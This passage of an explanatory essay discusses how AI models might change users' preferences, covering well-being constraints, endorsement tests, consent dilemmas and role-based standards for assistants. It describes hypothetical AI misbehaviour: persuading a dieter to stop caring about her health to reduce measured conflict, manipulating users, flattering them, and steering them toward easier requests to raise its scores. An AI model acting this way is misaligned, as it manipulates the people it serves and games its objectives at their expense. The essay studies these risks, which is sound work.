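Kanwal and Tran would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. If D_t measures the conflict at step t, the system must keep

Σ γᵗD_t ≤ ε,

where γ can give less weight to conflict further in the future and ε is the total the designers allow. An assistant that kept tempting a dieter with cakes could exceed the limit. But it could also reduce the conflict by persuading her to stop caring about her health.

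Another limit is whether she will endorse what happened when she looks back. Kanwal and Tran judge this by her final preferences, so someone whom the system has successfully manipulated may pass, as Bob would. They also want people's changing values to rest on sound beliefs and to be protected from manipulation. Because the endorsement test doesn't exclude Bob's conversion, these other requirements would have to, and they depend on a workable definition of manipulation.

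To judge how a preference changed, a system also has to know why. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift over time. An AI system should perhaps ignore the shift if they have stopped thinking about all the information in front of them, but it should follow their later judgements if they have gradually worked out what they think. Researchers have the same difficulty telling whether a payment has changed someone's values or only her beliefs.

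Asking for consent would avoid some of these problems. People sometimes set out to change their own tastes, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better, and an assistant could help with changes they request. But Derek might consent beforehand and object afterwards. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If it refuses, it overrides what she wants now, and if it agrees, her earlier instruction achieved nothing.

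A persuasive system could also influence whether people consent. The economist David George proposed judging changes in what people want by their second-order preferences, meaning what they want to want. He recognised that second-order preferences can change too, but thought they did so less often and could still serve as a standard if they did not change in step with first-order ones. An assistant that talks with someone every day might change both.

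### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by the standards appropriate to its role rather than by how well it satisfies a particular set of preferences. On their account, a good general-purpose assistant recognises that it may be wrong about what users value, and helps them think through hard choices without deciding for them which option is best. It lets their values change through exploration and reflection but does not manipulate them, and it may refuse to help them harm others. Such an assistant could discuss a poet's life honestly with Derek and help him try it if he chose to, without pushing him into it.

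They point out that developers already do something like this. People who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether the replies are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting their own preferences. The distinction matters for flattery. Users liked the flattering chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested, but an assistant that leaves people less willing to repair a friendship may still be doing its job badly.

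An AI system with a well-described role can still have an incentive to influence people. An assistant that adds up its scores across all requests can gain by steering people towards requests that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems that try to do well at whatever people ask but have no preference between one series of requests and another. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

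People also disagree about what a good assistant should do. One user wants a trainer that ignores her excuses, while another would find that intolerable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an assistant should allow values to change in acceptable ways, but deciding which ways are acceptable is much of the original problem. They think society will have to decide this collectively. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes principles that people with different values could endorse through a fair process, and these principles would differ between kinds of system. Since people can't negotiate every case, AI systems would use less demanding methods to approximate what they would agree to. A trainer might then be allowed to push its users harder than a news feed could. However, widely used AI systems may also influence the values people bring to such an agreement.

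Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people usually help each other acceptably well without a theory of which self to serve. But a friend who gets Diana off the sofa probably knows her well and isn't trying to influence millions of other people at the same time.
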